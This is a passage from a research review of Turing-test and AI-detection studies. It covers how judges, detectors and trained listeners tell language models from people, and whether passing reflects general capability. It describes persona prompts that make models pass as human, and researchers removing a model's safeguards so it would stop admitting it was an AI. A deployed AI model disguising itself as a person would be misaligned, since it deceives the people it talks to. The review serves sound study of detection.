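The experiment by Zhao and colleagues on written answers shows what a judge could have noticed. People, GPT-4 and GPT-5 had answered questions about eight of the Strange Stories, short tales from a psychological test. The researchers kept only answers with full marks, so judges couldn't find the machine by looking for a misunderstood story. They paired human answers with answers from GPT-4 (119 pairs) and GPT-5 (120 pairs). Each person judged one pair, looking for either the machine's answer or the human's, and then explained the choice. The two GPT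 models judged the same pairs. The table gives the judges' sensitivity (*d*′), where 0 is chance.

| Judge | Machine that wrote the answers | Looking for the machine's answer | Looking for the human's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

Against GPT-4, people were right roughly 75% of the time when asked to choose the machine's answer and 71% when asked to choose the human's. Against GPT-5, they were right roughly 65% and 55% of the time. The ten-point difference against GPT-5 is odd, because identifying one of two answers also identifies the other. People may have a clearer idea of how a machine writes than of how a person does. Jones and Bergen told their judges to choose the human, which was the harder task here. If the same is true of live conversation, asking judges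 to choose the machine instead would lower the machine's win rate.

The researchers' statistical model used twelve features of the text to pick out the human answer. It was right 98% of the time against GPT-4, whose answers were longer and more repetitive than people's and had fewer typing errors. Against GPT-5, whose answers were not longer than people's, its accuracy fell to 93%. The best remaining cues were GPT-5's denser punctuation and lack of typing errors.

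The researchers then fitted the same kind of model to the judges' choices to estimate how much weight judges gave each feature. They compared the two sets of weights on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that judges weighted the features exactly as the evidence warranted and −1 means that they weighted every feature in the wrong direction. Against GPT-4, people scored 0.78 when looking for the machine and 0.70 when looking for the human, mostly because they correctly attributed longer answers to the machine. Against GPT-5, they still relied on length and scored 0.62 and 0.35. As a judge, GPT-5 scored 0.92 on both tasks.

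People's explanations matched their choices fairly well in the GPT-4 experiment, scoring 0.62 and 0.64 on the same scale. The match was looser against GPT-5, and when people were looking for GPT-5's answer, the features they mentioned matched the features that predicted their choices no better than chance. GPT-5's explanations scored only 0.30. It wrote that detailed, readable and analytical answers pointed to a machine, but it treated those qualities as signs of a person when it chose. The reasons people give for their verdicts are therefore useful but imperfect evidence of how they decided, and a language model's reasons are weaker evidence.

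Zhao and colleagues compared people who used a chatbot at least a few times a week with those who used one less often, and frequent users did better in one of the four comparisons. The two groups were equally good at spotting GPT-4. Frequent users were better at finding GPT-5's answer, because they had stopped relying on length and paid attention to punctuation and typing errors, but they had no advantage when asked to find the human's. This might explain why Jones and Bergen, whose judges always looked for the human, found no benefit from chatbot use. Frequent users may also differ from other people in ways unrelated to practice.

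### The Finnish test

Otto Segersven and Pentti Henttonen ran the Finnish test described in *Cultural Competence in Context* in May 2026. They expected the machine to fail because language models learn from much less Finnish than English, and because everyday spoken Finnish (*puhekieli*) differs greatly from the written standard. Participants came from a Tampere University database, and 36 of the 66 who registered finished the experiment.

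Each participant was a judge and a human witness at the same time. A judge typed a question, which the software sent to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2. The software showed both answers together, so the judge couldn't use reply speed as a clue. The judge then chose which answer they thought came from the human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict.

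The researchers had the model write its own persona. They described the experiment to it and asked it to suggest a prompt. It proposed a Finn aged 18 to 35 who chats casually, forgets details and sometimes dodges a question. The researchers added only an instruction to make each answer about as long as the human's. Letting the model write its own prompt partly answers the complaint that the researchers deserve the credit for a pass. But the length instruction was a real help, because it removed a cue that people rely on heavily.

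Segersven and Henttonen scored the verdicts with an identification ratio, which is the number of correct verdicts minus wrong ones, divided by the total. Verdicts with the lowest confidence rating counted as undecided. A ratio of 0 corresponds to chance, and the model passed if the average ratio for the final verdicts did not differ significantly from 0.

| | Correct | Wrong | Undecided | Ratio |
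|---|---|---|---|---|
| 178 interim verdicts | 37% | 39% | 24% | −0.02 |
| 36 final verdicts | 47% | 44% | 8% | 0.03 |

With so few final verdicts, the true ratio could be anywhere from about −0.30 to 0.36, so the judges may have had a real advantage. The test is more informative about how they made mistakes.

| Basis of the interim verdict | Verdicts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a personal life, such as memories, feelings and tastes | 73 | 0.14 |
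| Language, such as slang, grammar and spelling | 58 | −0.35 |
| Known or supposed limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
| Physical surroundings and the senses | 14 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

Judges who relied on language did much worse than chance. Sixteen of them gave *puhekieli* (colloquial Finnish) as a reason, in 23 verdicts, and always took it as a sign of a person. They were right twice, undecided six times and wrong 15 times. One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. The human suggested taking up exercise sooner and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge picked the other witness as the human, despite its vaguer advice, because it had left out a comma and used a colloquial verb form.

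Without the 58 verdicts based on language, the ratio for the remaining 120 would have been about 0.13, so the judges had some ability that their mistaken belief about language cancelled out. That belief was sound in earlier studies of this kind, where the impostors were people pretending to belong to a group and language was the most reliable way to expose them.

The figures for the other strategies are less certain. The positive ratios for personal life and for the limits of language models are only borderline significant, and the two researchers who categorized the verdicts initially disagreed about 39% of them. In an earlier test by Segersven and Ilkka Arminen among rock climbers, by contrast, the model knew the slang and facts of climbing but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Judges who share an unusual physical experience may be able to use it as Kapor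 expected, even if general questions about bodily life help little.

### People who only read the transcript

A judge who holds the conversation can follow up on a suspicious answer. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, measured how well people judge when they can only read the transcript. They used 500 transcripts from the public website where Jones and Bergen had tested GPT-4 in 2023, half of them with human witnesses. Each of 109 undergraduates judged 50 transcripts, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the same transcripts.

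| Judge | Correct verdicts | Best GPT-4 witness called human |
|---|---|---|
| Original live judges | 64.8% | 50.9% |
| Students reading transcripts | 48.6% | 78% |
| GPT-4 reading transcripts | 36.4% | 70.9% |

The students judged real people to be human only 58% of the time, less often than they judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human. (The paper twice gives 58.2% as the students' overall accuracy, but this seems to be the same figure mislabelled.) They were paying attention, since they identified ELIZA as a machine 85% of the time.

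Some of the 16-point gap between live judges and readers may come from differences between the two groups rather than between their tasks, because the live judges were volunteers who had come to the website to play. But readers recognised people and ELIZA about as well as live judges did, and did worse only on the GPT witnesses, as one would expect if follow-up questions matter most against a capable machine.

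Readers did worse on longer transcripts. Live judges could stop as soon as they were sure, so the short transcripts were often the ones in which a witness had already given itself away. The result therefore doesn't show that more conversation makes the machine harder to detect.

### Language models and detectors as judges

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a machine can read both conversations from one of Jones and Bergen's five-minute three-party games and tell which one has the human witness. It contains 557 such pairs, and the human figures come from the judges in the original games.

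| Judge | All pairs | Machine without a persona | Machine with the persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Original live judges | 55% | 69% | 40% |

Older and smaller language models did badly, with GPT-4 right 48% of the time and GPT-3.5 40%. The newest models tested were far more accurate than the people who had asked the questions, but the persona reduced even these models' accuracy to a little above chance.

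GPTZero, a commercial program that detects machine text from its statistical patterns, was right in 89% of pairs, and the persona made little difference to its accuracy. It identified ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, only 59% of the time, because it was trained to recognise language models' writing and ELIZA isn't a language model. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time. Without the ELIZA games, GPTZero's accuracy was about 90% or slightly higher.

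This is the best evidence about the games that GPT-4.5 won. The transcripts contained enough information to identify the machine about nine times in ten, even though most live judges chose wrongly. The 73% win rate therefore reflects what people fail to notice at least as much as how closely the machine resembles a person.

The judges may not be as accurate against current systems because, as Hager and colleagues point out, the best judges are newer than the witnesses and may have been trained on text by those witnesses. The language-model witnesses all date from 2025 or earlier and used a single persona. The wager's ban on help from a machine intelligence would presumably rule out detectors in any case.

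AI judges sometimes do worse than people. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), nine models given audio recordings of conversations averaged 45%, and the best scored 63%, compared with 73% for human listeners.

### Training judges

People can quickly get better at recognizing AI text if they get feedback on their guesses. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words. One passage was from a real text and the other was GPT-4o's continuation of the same text. Participants who learned the answer after each pair were right 65% of the time, compared with 55% for those who didn't. Without feedback, people made the most mistakes when they felt most confident. Each participant practiced on only 17 pairs, so longer training might help more. An earlier review, *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024),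 mentions a similar gain among English teachers, from 61% to 67% on student essays, after a little exposure and self-training.

The evidence for learning is weaker in live conversation. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), American middle-school pupils played a game on two days and saw everyone's identity at the end of each game. Three pupils chatted for 100 seconds with three bots, each impersonating one of them, and then voted on whom to remove. Three of a pupil's five possible targets were bots, so a random vote at the start of a game would hit a bot 60% of the time. The share of votes cast against bots rose from 79% on the first day to 87% on the second, although the researchers had given the bots more personal details for the second day. The improvement was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.10).

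On the second day, the share of the pupils' messages that relied on things the bots couldn't know rose from 3% to 15%. One pupil asked what colour the wall was. The same pupil asked how many people were in the chat, and found that a bot would answer six when only three were human. Judges in a remote test can't ask about a shared room, but they can ask about other facts that a machine has no access to. Two researchers who read the full transcripts at leisure were right about 92% of the time. The bots ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, so a stronger model might have avoided some of these mistakes.

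### Experts and paid judges

The best human results come from people who write with language models for a living. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers $2 a text to judge whether articles of under 1,000words were written by a journalist or a machine. Four who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, correctly identified 57% of the machine-written articles but mislabeled 52% of the human-written ones, which is close to guessing. Five who often used the models for writing identified 93% and mislabeled only about 4%. The majority vote of those five was wrong about one article in 300.

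Russell and colleagues found the first of these experts, a freelancer with an almost perfect score, and then recruited four others with similar experience, who all did nearly as well. The five were therefore not simply the luckiest people in a large group, and they received no training or feedback. Pay alone can't explain why they outperformed the weaker judges, who earned the same. The three-party test in which Rahimov and colleagues offered a 50-cent bonus doesn't isolate the effect of money.

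The experts looked for words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and for tidy structures and vaguely optimistic endings. They also knew that people make more grammatical errors than machines do. Errors are a good clue to a human author in a news article, but they mislead judges in a chat with a model told to write carelessly, as they did the Finnish judges. One expert made a similar mistake even with articles, by treating informality as a sign of a human author. This expert caught between 87% and 100% of the machine-written articles in the first three rounds, but only 17% when the researchers switched to OpenAI's o1-pro, and none when they also told the model to write more like a person. The other four experts mostly remained accurate, so the majority vote was still reliable.

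A background in computing is not the same as this kind of experience. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026), in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, put 17 people, 13 of them from computing, into three-minute group chats with small open models. Each chat had four participants, and all of them, including the models, had to say who was human. The people were 72% accurate and the models 47%. According to the paper, an answer counted as correct only if it named every human and nobody else, but its other figures fit better with scoring the verdict on each participant separately. If so, someone who gave the same verdict on everybody could also have reached 72%. The people showed some skill, but the experiment provides little evidence on whether computing experts are better judges than anyone else.

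None of these studies shows that any group of people can reliably detect current models in live conversation. The experts who did well read finished articles, which are much longer than chat messages, and the newest model whose text they judged was o1-pro. ChatGPT 5.2 in the Finnish test is the most recent model that people questioned directly, and those judges had no special training. An obvious next experiment would be to recruit people like Russell's experts, let them practise with feedback against persona-prompted models, and then test them on a model they haven't encountered.

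None of these studies tested judges over an hour or more of sustained questioning. Some of the Finnish games lasted up to 100 minutes, but the median judge asked only five questions. A two-hour interview at the pace of Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games would contain about 175 messages. A judge could try the questions about language, discover that they don't work, and still have most of the interview left for other approaches.

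## Tests with speech, images and imitation of a particular person

A machine that passes in typed chat may still fail when the judge can hear it, send it pictures, or compare it with a friend it is imitating. This matters for forecasts such as the Metaculus question on the first general AI system, which requires a two-hour test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio files.

### Nine systems that talk

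*Human or Machine?* reports a test of nine speech-to-speech systems, which listen to a person and answer aloud. The judges heard recordings of 20 to 60 seconds, rather than talking to the systems themselves, and said whether the second speaker was a human or a machine.

The researchers used three kinds of recording:

- For the human-machine dialogues, 28 volunteers talked to the systems in a studio. In pilot runs the systems kept mentioning that they were assistants. In some dialogues, the volunteers therefore opened with an opinion, such as a preference for evening showers. In others, a facilitator gave the system a role before the recording began, such as the volunteer's mother hearing about a bad exam result. Some prompts also told the system to sound more human. The researchers discarded recordings in which a system still revealed what it was.
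- The human-human dialogues came partly from existing collections and partly from new recordings with the same opening lines.
- For the imitated dialogues, two text-to-speech programs read out scripts in cloned voices. Some scripts were lightly edited human conversations, and GPT-4o wrote the rest.

The researchers also evened out the pauses and the volume. They left out many human dialogues in which people interrupted each other, because many of the systems can't do that yet. These choices removed clues that would have helped the judges.

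An online game collected 2,968 verdicts from 397 people. The table shows how often they called the second speaker human.

| Second speaker | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Real person | 87% | 70% |
| Nari Dia (text-to-speech) | 38% | not tested |
| Spark-TTS (text-to-speech) | 26% | 37% |
| Kimi-K1.5 | 31% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | not tested |
| Doubao-Pro 1.5 | 22% | 22% |
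| Hunyuan-TurboS | 20% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 13% |
| ChatGLM-4.5 | 12% | 10% |
| Qwen3 | 7% | 16% |
| iFLYTEK-Spark | not tested | 14% |

No system passed. Across both languages, judges called the nine systems human about 16% of the time and real people about 70% of the time. That gives a sensitivity (*d*′) of about 1.5, compared with 0.34 for GPT-4 in the controlled text experiment of 2024. The English results are less reliable than the Chinese ones. Real people's combined rate is so close to their Chinese rate that English dialogues can account for only a small share of the verdicts on them, perhaps one in twenty. Kimi's 31% may therefore come from a few recordings that did well by chance.

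GPT-4o's results are far below its 77% pass rate with undergraduates in typed chat, where it had a detailed persona prompt. Without a persona, it won only 22% of its three-party text games. The speech systems were given at most a role and a sentence or two of instructions, so weak prompting may explain some of their failure.

The imitated dialogues suggest that the voice also matters. Judges called the speaker human in only 36% of them, even though many of the scripts were close to what real people had said. That is still more than twice the rate for the speech-to-speech systems, which had to generate the words as well as the speech.

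### What gave the voices away

To find out why the systems failed, 36 graduate students rated the dialogues on 18 features, from strongly machine-like to strongly human-like. The systems scored close to people on remembering what had been said, on logic and on pronunciation. They did worse on the sound and manner of their speech:

- Their rhythm and intonation were too regular, and they put little stress on important words, or stressed the wrong ones.
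- They seldom hesitated, said "um" or hedged with words like "probably", and their speech lacked breathing sounds.
- Their emotional tone was flat, even where the words expressed feeling.
- They agreed, thanked and apologised too much, and spoke in the formal style of written text. One answered a plan to spend five days in Korea by calling it an amazing and fantastic choice.

Three experts who knew which speakers were machines reviewed these ratings and changed 29% of the scores, typically by about two points on a five-point scale. The final scores may therefore partly reflect how the experts expected a machine to sound.

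The human listeners were right 73% of the time, but always answering "machine" would have been right 67% of the time, because the second speaker was a machine in about two-thirds of the recordings. If people and machines count equally, the listeners' accuracy was about 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. The nine AI judges averaged 45% before this adjustment and about 49% after it. Most of them strongly favoured one answer. GPT-4o's audio version took nearly every speaker for human, so it recognised 96% of the real people but less than 1% of the text-to-speech voices.

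The researchers then trained one of these models, Qwen2.5-Omni, to rate the 18 features and base its verdict on the ratings. Its accuracy rose from 42% to 96%, and it correctly classified 93% of the text-to-speech dialogues, a kind absent from its training data. Like the transcripts of GPT-4.5's text games, the recordings contained much more evidence than human judges used.

Listeners who said they were very familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the least familiar. Familiarity had made no difference in the three-party text games. Familiarity may help more with voices, or people who know AI well may be quicker to suspect a machine. In this game, suspecting a machine more often raised a listener's score whether or not they could hear a difference.

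### Pictures, words and eye movements

In a test with images, a judge could send both witnesses a photograph and ask what it shows. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues studied whether judges can tell a machine's answers to such questions from a person's in *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* They collected 36,499 answers from 636 people and 37 AI models on three language tasks and three vision tasks. In 72,191 trials, 1,916 human judges then said whether each answer came from a human or a machine. Half of the answers were human. The study also used ten AI judges.

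| Task | Human answers recognised | Machine answers recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a word associated with another word | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Write a caption for a picture | 67% | 46% | 57% |
| Hold a conversation on a set topic | 66% | 47% | 57% |
| Look at a picture (judges see the eye movements) | 63% | 50% | 57% |
| Name the main colour of a picture | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Name three things in a picture | 53% | 63% | 58% |

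Machines were hardest to detect in word association, where the judge had only one word to evaluate. They were about equally hard to detect in the other five tasks.

Low detectability can also mean that the judges don't know what to look for. In some control trials, Zhang and colleagues laid a person's eye movements over the wrong picture, and judges did no better than chance. But when the "eye" stayed fixed on one random point, judges recognised it as artificial 82% of the time. The 57% for eye movements is therefore weak evidence that the models look at pictures as people do. A simple statistical classifier trained on the eye movements correctly identified about 80% of both the human and the machine ones.

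Small differences can still add up over a long interview. Suppose a judge sends 25 pictures to both witnesses, decides for each caption whether it seems human, and picks the witness with more human-seeming captions. With the rates in the table, the judge would be right about 83% of the time if the 25 impressions were independent. The true figure would be lower, because a judge who misreads one caption will probably misread similar ones.

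The method also depends on machine answers differing from human ones, and a better model's answers may not differ enough. When GPT-4o did all six tasks, judges' average accuracy ranged from 44% for naming objects to 56% for eye movements. A judge who asked GPT-4o what was in a set of photographs would probably learn little from the answers, at least without training. Giving judges feedback on a few dozen practice trials produced only small gains, none statistically significant. The 33 AI experts recognised machine answers better than other judges did, but were no better at recognising human ones.

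### The same study's live conversations

The conversation task was much easier for a machine than a Turing test. The judges read finished chats about subjects such as films or sport, in which nobody had tried to expose a machine. By the published percentages, they recognised a machine 56% of the time when it had talked to a person, but only 43% of the time when it had talked to another machine. A person in the same chat probably gave the judges something to compare the machine with.

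Zhang and colleagues also built a mobile app for live three-party tests, in which judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5. The judges were right in all ten conversations, which averaged 2.5 exchanges each. In three of them, the person pretended to be a machine while the machine told the truth. The other seven are too few to rule out a true win rate for GPT-3.5 as high as about 41%.

GPT-3.5 posed as an invented person, such as a 31-year-old chef with a brother in organic farming, but it sometimes answered personal or unsafe questions by saying it was an AI program. The researchers therefore disabled the safeguards of Llama-3-70B and ran another 188 trials with it. Judges now made mistakes, but they became more accurate with more exchanges, up to the maximum of eight.

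The second result supports the idea that a model's trained refusals can make it fail a test it might otherwise pass. It also suggests that a few more questions help a judge when a conversation is very short. Jones and Bergen found at most a small benefit from tripling the length of their text games, but those games were already longer than most of the conversations here.

### Imitating one particular person

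Wellyanto and colleagues designed the Personal Imitation Game to test whether people can tell if a message really comes from a friend. A judge chats for up to ten minutes with two people in a shared room. One is the target, whom the judge knows, and the other is an impersonator who also knows the target. The judge has to say which is which.

The game bans questions such as what the judge gave the target for their last birthday. Everyone has to discuss an assigned problem instead, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. This makes the game much easier for an impersonator than a real conversation between friends.

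In ten groups of three people who knew one another well, judges identified the real target in 17 of 30 rounds (57%), which is not significantly better than guessing. Most groups used cues such as vocabulary, emojis and sociability, but an impersonator who knew the target could copy these.

The researchers then built a machine to impersonate their lead author. He supplied 434,085 messages from eleven years of chats on six platforms, the results of a 120-item personality questionnaire, a description of his writing habits, and a 2,400-word autobiography. The machine used Gemini 1.5 Pro without retraining it. Whenever someone wrote in the game, it searched the archive for the 50 passages most similar to the current chat and added them to the prompt with the other material. It then waited at least ten seconds and displayed the reply at human typing speed.

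The judges were 20 of the author's friends, all men, who had known him for two to thirteen years. They came in pairs and did not know a machine was involved.

| Who played the author | Who impersonated him | Rounds | Machine chosen as the author |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine | A friend | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| The author himself | The machine | 20 | 7 (35%) |

Neither result differs significantly from 50%. The friends were right in 13 of 20 rounds, so they may well have been able to tell the author from the machine. But a significant result required 15 correct answers, and judges with a true accuracy of 65% would reach that in only about a quarter of such studies. The author was also at a disadvantage because he had to answer two chats at once. Each judge had already been in a round in which the machine played the author, so the machine's style may have seemed familiar.

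The judges' task also differed from the one in a Turing test. They thought they were choosing between two people they knew, and had no reason to look for a machine. When the researchers asked afterwards whether any player might have been an AI, 6 of the 20 judges said they had suspected it.

The machine's most noticeable fault was overdoing the author's habits. Friends noticed too many emojis, three messages that opened with "Yo bruh" in the same format, and a "let's gooooo" earlier in the chat than he would have used it. It also didn't react when one friend called it incompetent, although the real author would have objected. When the real author mentioned New Orleans, one friend recognised him because they had been there together for a bachelor party. The machine received the same exchange but didn't respond to it.

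Wellyanto and colleagues report that in an experiment called the Individual Turing Test, current methods of imitating a particular person failed with acquaintances but did far better with strangers. They also report that IMPersona's judges, all of whom knew the target, called its best version human 44% of the time.

This difference matters for the Kurzweil–Kapor wager, whose rules bar judges who know the human witnesses. A team could base its machine on a volunteer no judge has met, whose messages would give it a richer and more consistent past than an invented biography would. It is unclear whether it could use that past for two hours, since the machine in this test was already repeating itself within ten minutes.

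### From text to calls

A machine that fails a text test will probably also fail a test that uses several media, because the judge can still type questions. Passing in text is weaker evidence of how a machine would do in that test, since it shows that the machine can find suitable things to say, which it also needs to do on a call, but not that it can say them in a convincing voice.

The Metaculus question specifies audio files, which are easier for a machine than a live call because it can write its answer first and have a separate program read it aloud. The imitated dialogues are therefore a better guide to that question than the speech-to-speech systems. On a live call, the judge could also interrupt the witness or listen for an odd delay. The speech test removed most of these ways to detect a machine, so the same systems would probably have done even worse on a live call. None of these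 three studies used live video, where a machine would also have to synchronize a face with the voice.

All the speech systems tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may sound much more natural. The tested systems' failure does not directly affect the wager, which uses only text. For the question on the first general AI system, it means that win rates from text games probably overstate how well systems would do on the Turing condition.

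## Whether passing indicates general capability

Turing thought a judge could ask about almost any of "the fields of human endeavour". A machine that answers as well as a person on every subject must have something like a person's range of abilities, or at least those that people can show in writing. This is the best reason to treat a pass as a sign of general capability, meaning the ability to do well at a wide range of intellectual tasks. But a judge asks only a few questions, so a machine can pass by answering just those well.

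Philosophers have mostly argued about whether passing proves that a machine can think or reason at all. Forecasters usually want to know what a system can do, whether or not it thinks. The philosophers' arguments are still useful to forecasters because much of the dispute is about what we can infer from a few good answers about all the answers a machine might have given.

### Block's machine with stored replies

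In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block set out to show that a machine could converse perfectly without any intelligence. He first made the standard stricter by removing the judges, who can be gullible, and supposing that everyone agrees on what counts as a sensible reply. He also required the machine to be capable of replying sensibly to whatever anyone types, since a good performance can be luck. He then described a machine that meets this standard.

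1. Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite, because there are only so many ways to combine letters.
2. They keep the conversations in which one side's replies are all sensible. To give the machine a personality, they might choose replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
3. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line.
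4. After each new message from the judge, the machine searches for conversations that match everything typed so far.

Ned Block describes a hypothetical machine that can converse sensibly for an hour because its programmers stored a reply to everything a judge might say. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it, and Block says the machine itself has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it, so good conversation alone can't prove intelligence.

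Nobody could build the full machine. Block roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. He adds that a real machine wouldn't need to be so good. People misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a smaller store of conversations combined with tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as most people. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a journal article replying to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

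A forecaster may not care who wins that argument, since a machine that could reply sensibly to any question for an hour would be remarkable even if it had no thoughts. Block's example is more useful as a warning about how little ability a pass requires. If a judge asks for the proof of a theorem, the machine gives Aunt Bertha's answer, which is probably that she has no idea, and this doesn't count against it because a person could say the same. The machine would also be unable to reply once the hour was over, so a perfect performance in one hour doesn't guarantee that it could continue into the next.

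### Shieber's reply

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block's machine is logically possible but argues that no machine small enough to fit in the universe could work that way. He compares the test to an interactive proof, a method from theoretical computer science in which one party convinces another of a claim by answering randomly chosen questions.

In his example, a prover claims that two large networks of points and lines have different structures, which is very hard to check directly. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks, scrambles its layout and asks the prover which one it came from. If the structures differ, the prover can work out the answer. If they are the same, the prover can only guess, and has a 1 in 2*ᵏ* chance of being right *k* times in a row, or about one in a million for 20 rounds.

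Shieber argues that a judge can test a general capacity to converse in much the same way. Suppose the judge draws *k* lines of questioning at random from all possible ones, and passes a machine that responds sensibly to at least three-quarters of them. The chance of passing a machine that could respond sensibly to fewer than half of all possible lines of questioning is then below e^(−*k*/16). This limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 lines of questioning and about 1 in 140 million for 300.

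A machine that answers from stored replies would need only a few if the questions were known in advance. But if the judge chooses them at random, the machine needs replies to a large share of all possible questions, and their number grows exponentially with their length. English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are roughly 2ⁿ question sequences of *n* characters. Shieber estimates that the accessible universe can store at most 10²⁰⁰ bits, which is between 2⁶⁶⁴ and 2⁶⁶⁵. A complete table of replies would therefore not fit once the questions reached about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say aloud. Even if his estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, about 4,000 characters would be enough to exceed the universe's capacity.

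The same calculation gives a much lower limit for a real language model. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, which at 16 bits each hold about 6.5 trillion bits, or roughly 2⁴³. A table of that size could not cover unrestricted questions longer than about 43 characters, or nine words. If the model can handle unrestricted questions longer than that, it must be doing more than finding stored replies.

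Shieber's argument depends on several assumptions about how the test works:

- **The judge's questions must come from the whole range of possible ones.** Shieber mentions the "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to topics that the program handles well. Lay judges can do something similar by accident. Most of the five-minute games run by Jones and Bergen included small talk, and a machine can prepare for that.
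- **The machine's storage must have a limit.** Block had suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible, in which case a machine the size of a human head could hold the whole table. Shieber replies that physics limits the information in any region of space, however finely matter divides.
- **The machine must produce its own replies.** Shieber gives a six-line program that talks to two judges at once by forwarding each judge's messages to the other. Both judges have a sensible conversation, and the program has contributed nothing.

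He also points out that an interactive proof convinces only the person who asks the questions. A reader of the transcript can't be sure that the questioner chose the questions freely. An impressive conversation published by a developer is therefore much weaker evidence for readers than it would be for an independent judge who took part in it.

Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument, and leaves open whether some other argument against the test succeeds. He gives good reasons to rule out a complete table of replies in practice, but many systems are possible between such a table and a machine that can reason about anything. A model might have learnt general rules for chatting about films and work without learning any for algebra, and a judge who never mentions algebra would not discover this.

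### French and the seagulls

The psychologist Robert French accepted that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but thought the test was nearly useless because intelligent machines would fail it. *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) illustrates this with a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there decide that a machine can certainly fly if they cannot tell it from a seagull on their radar screens. Helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds all fail this test, so it is a test for flying like a seagull. French thought that Turing had likewise proposed a test for thinking like a human.

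He expected computers to fail on what he called subcognitive questions, whose answers depend on unconscious associations. The day before the test, the judge asks a group of people to rate, from 0 to 10, how good "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear, or dry leaves as a hiding place. During the test, the judge asks both witnesses the same 50 to 100 questions and decides that the human is the one whose ratings are closer to the group's average.

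French argued that nobody could program all these associations into a computer, because people acquire them over a lifetime through experiences such as falling off bicycles and tasting strawberries. Even somebody with eyes on their knees would have noticeably different associations, he argued, because they would experience riding a bicycle or wearing long trousers differently. He therefore thought typed questions could reveal physical differences that Turing had meant to hide. In *Peeking behind the screen*, French (2000) repeated that no computer without human experience of the world could pass a rigorous test.

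Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a computer without a body can answer such questions using statistics from a very large collection of text. Later results have favoured Turney's view. Language models learn mainly from text, and judges in three-party games have often picked them over real people as the human. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, judges were also little better than chance at detecting machines by word association, a test close to what French had in mind.

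French could fairly object that none of these judges polled people beforehand and compared ratings, as his rigorous test requires. But his procedure might mistake the machine for the human, because a model trained on the writing of millions of people may give ratings close to the average, whereas any one person has quirks. If the human witness's ratings typically differ from the average by two points and the machine's by one, the machine will usually be closer to the average, and French's rule will identify it as the human.

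His argument about failure holds up better than his prediction. A system can fail because it differs from people in ways unrelated to how well it reasons, just as a helicopter differs from a seagull but can still fly. His reason for trusting a pass applies only to the demanding test he described, because a judge who makes small talk for five minutes doesn't test the associations a person forms over a lifetime.

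### Comparing win rates with capability

Win rates do not measure general capability, because they can change greatly when only a model's instructions change. GPT-4.5's win rate roughly doubled when Jones and Bergen gave it a persona prompt, though its training was the same. Without a persona, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, which cannot add two numbers or summarise a paragraph. GPT-4o can do both, and it passed a two-party test with a persona, so its poor result without one is very weak evidence about its abilities.

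If passing indicated general capability, win rates would also differ clearly between models of very different ability. In the 15-minute games, GPT-5 won 59% and LLaMa-3.1-405B won 56%, both with the persona prompt. GPT-5 came out about a year later and is far ahead on standard tests of mathematics, science and programming. The difference in ability is probably smaller than GPT-5's best published scores suggest, because Jones and Bergen used a chat version ("gpt-5-chat-latest") and many of those scores come from versions that reason at length before answering. Even so, a gap of less than four points in win rate is small for models that differ this much on standard tests.

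This comparison can't rule out an effect of capability. With about 150 games per model, the results are compatible with anything from a 7-point lead for LLaMa to a 15-point lead for GPT-5. But even a 15-point lead would be smaller than the 18 points the persona prompt added to LLaMa's win rate in the five-minute games.

GPT-4.5 played 254 games with the persona prompt. If these were typical of the five-minute games, judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only about 30 of them, so skill at mathematics or science had little chance to affect the verdict in the rest.

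Passing seems to require some ability, since the small Llama model that Rahimov and colleagues tested lost most of its games despite a humanlike prompt. A system probably needs to follow a conversation and stay in character before a persona prompt can help it much. Once it can do both, better reasoning may make little difference to its win rate.

### Hiding speed and knowledge

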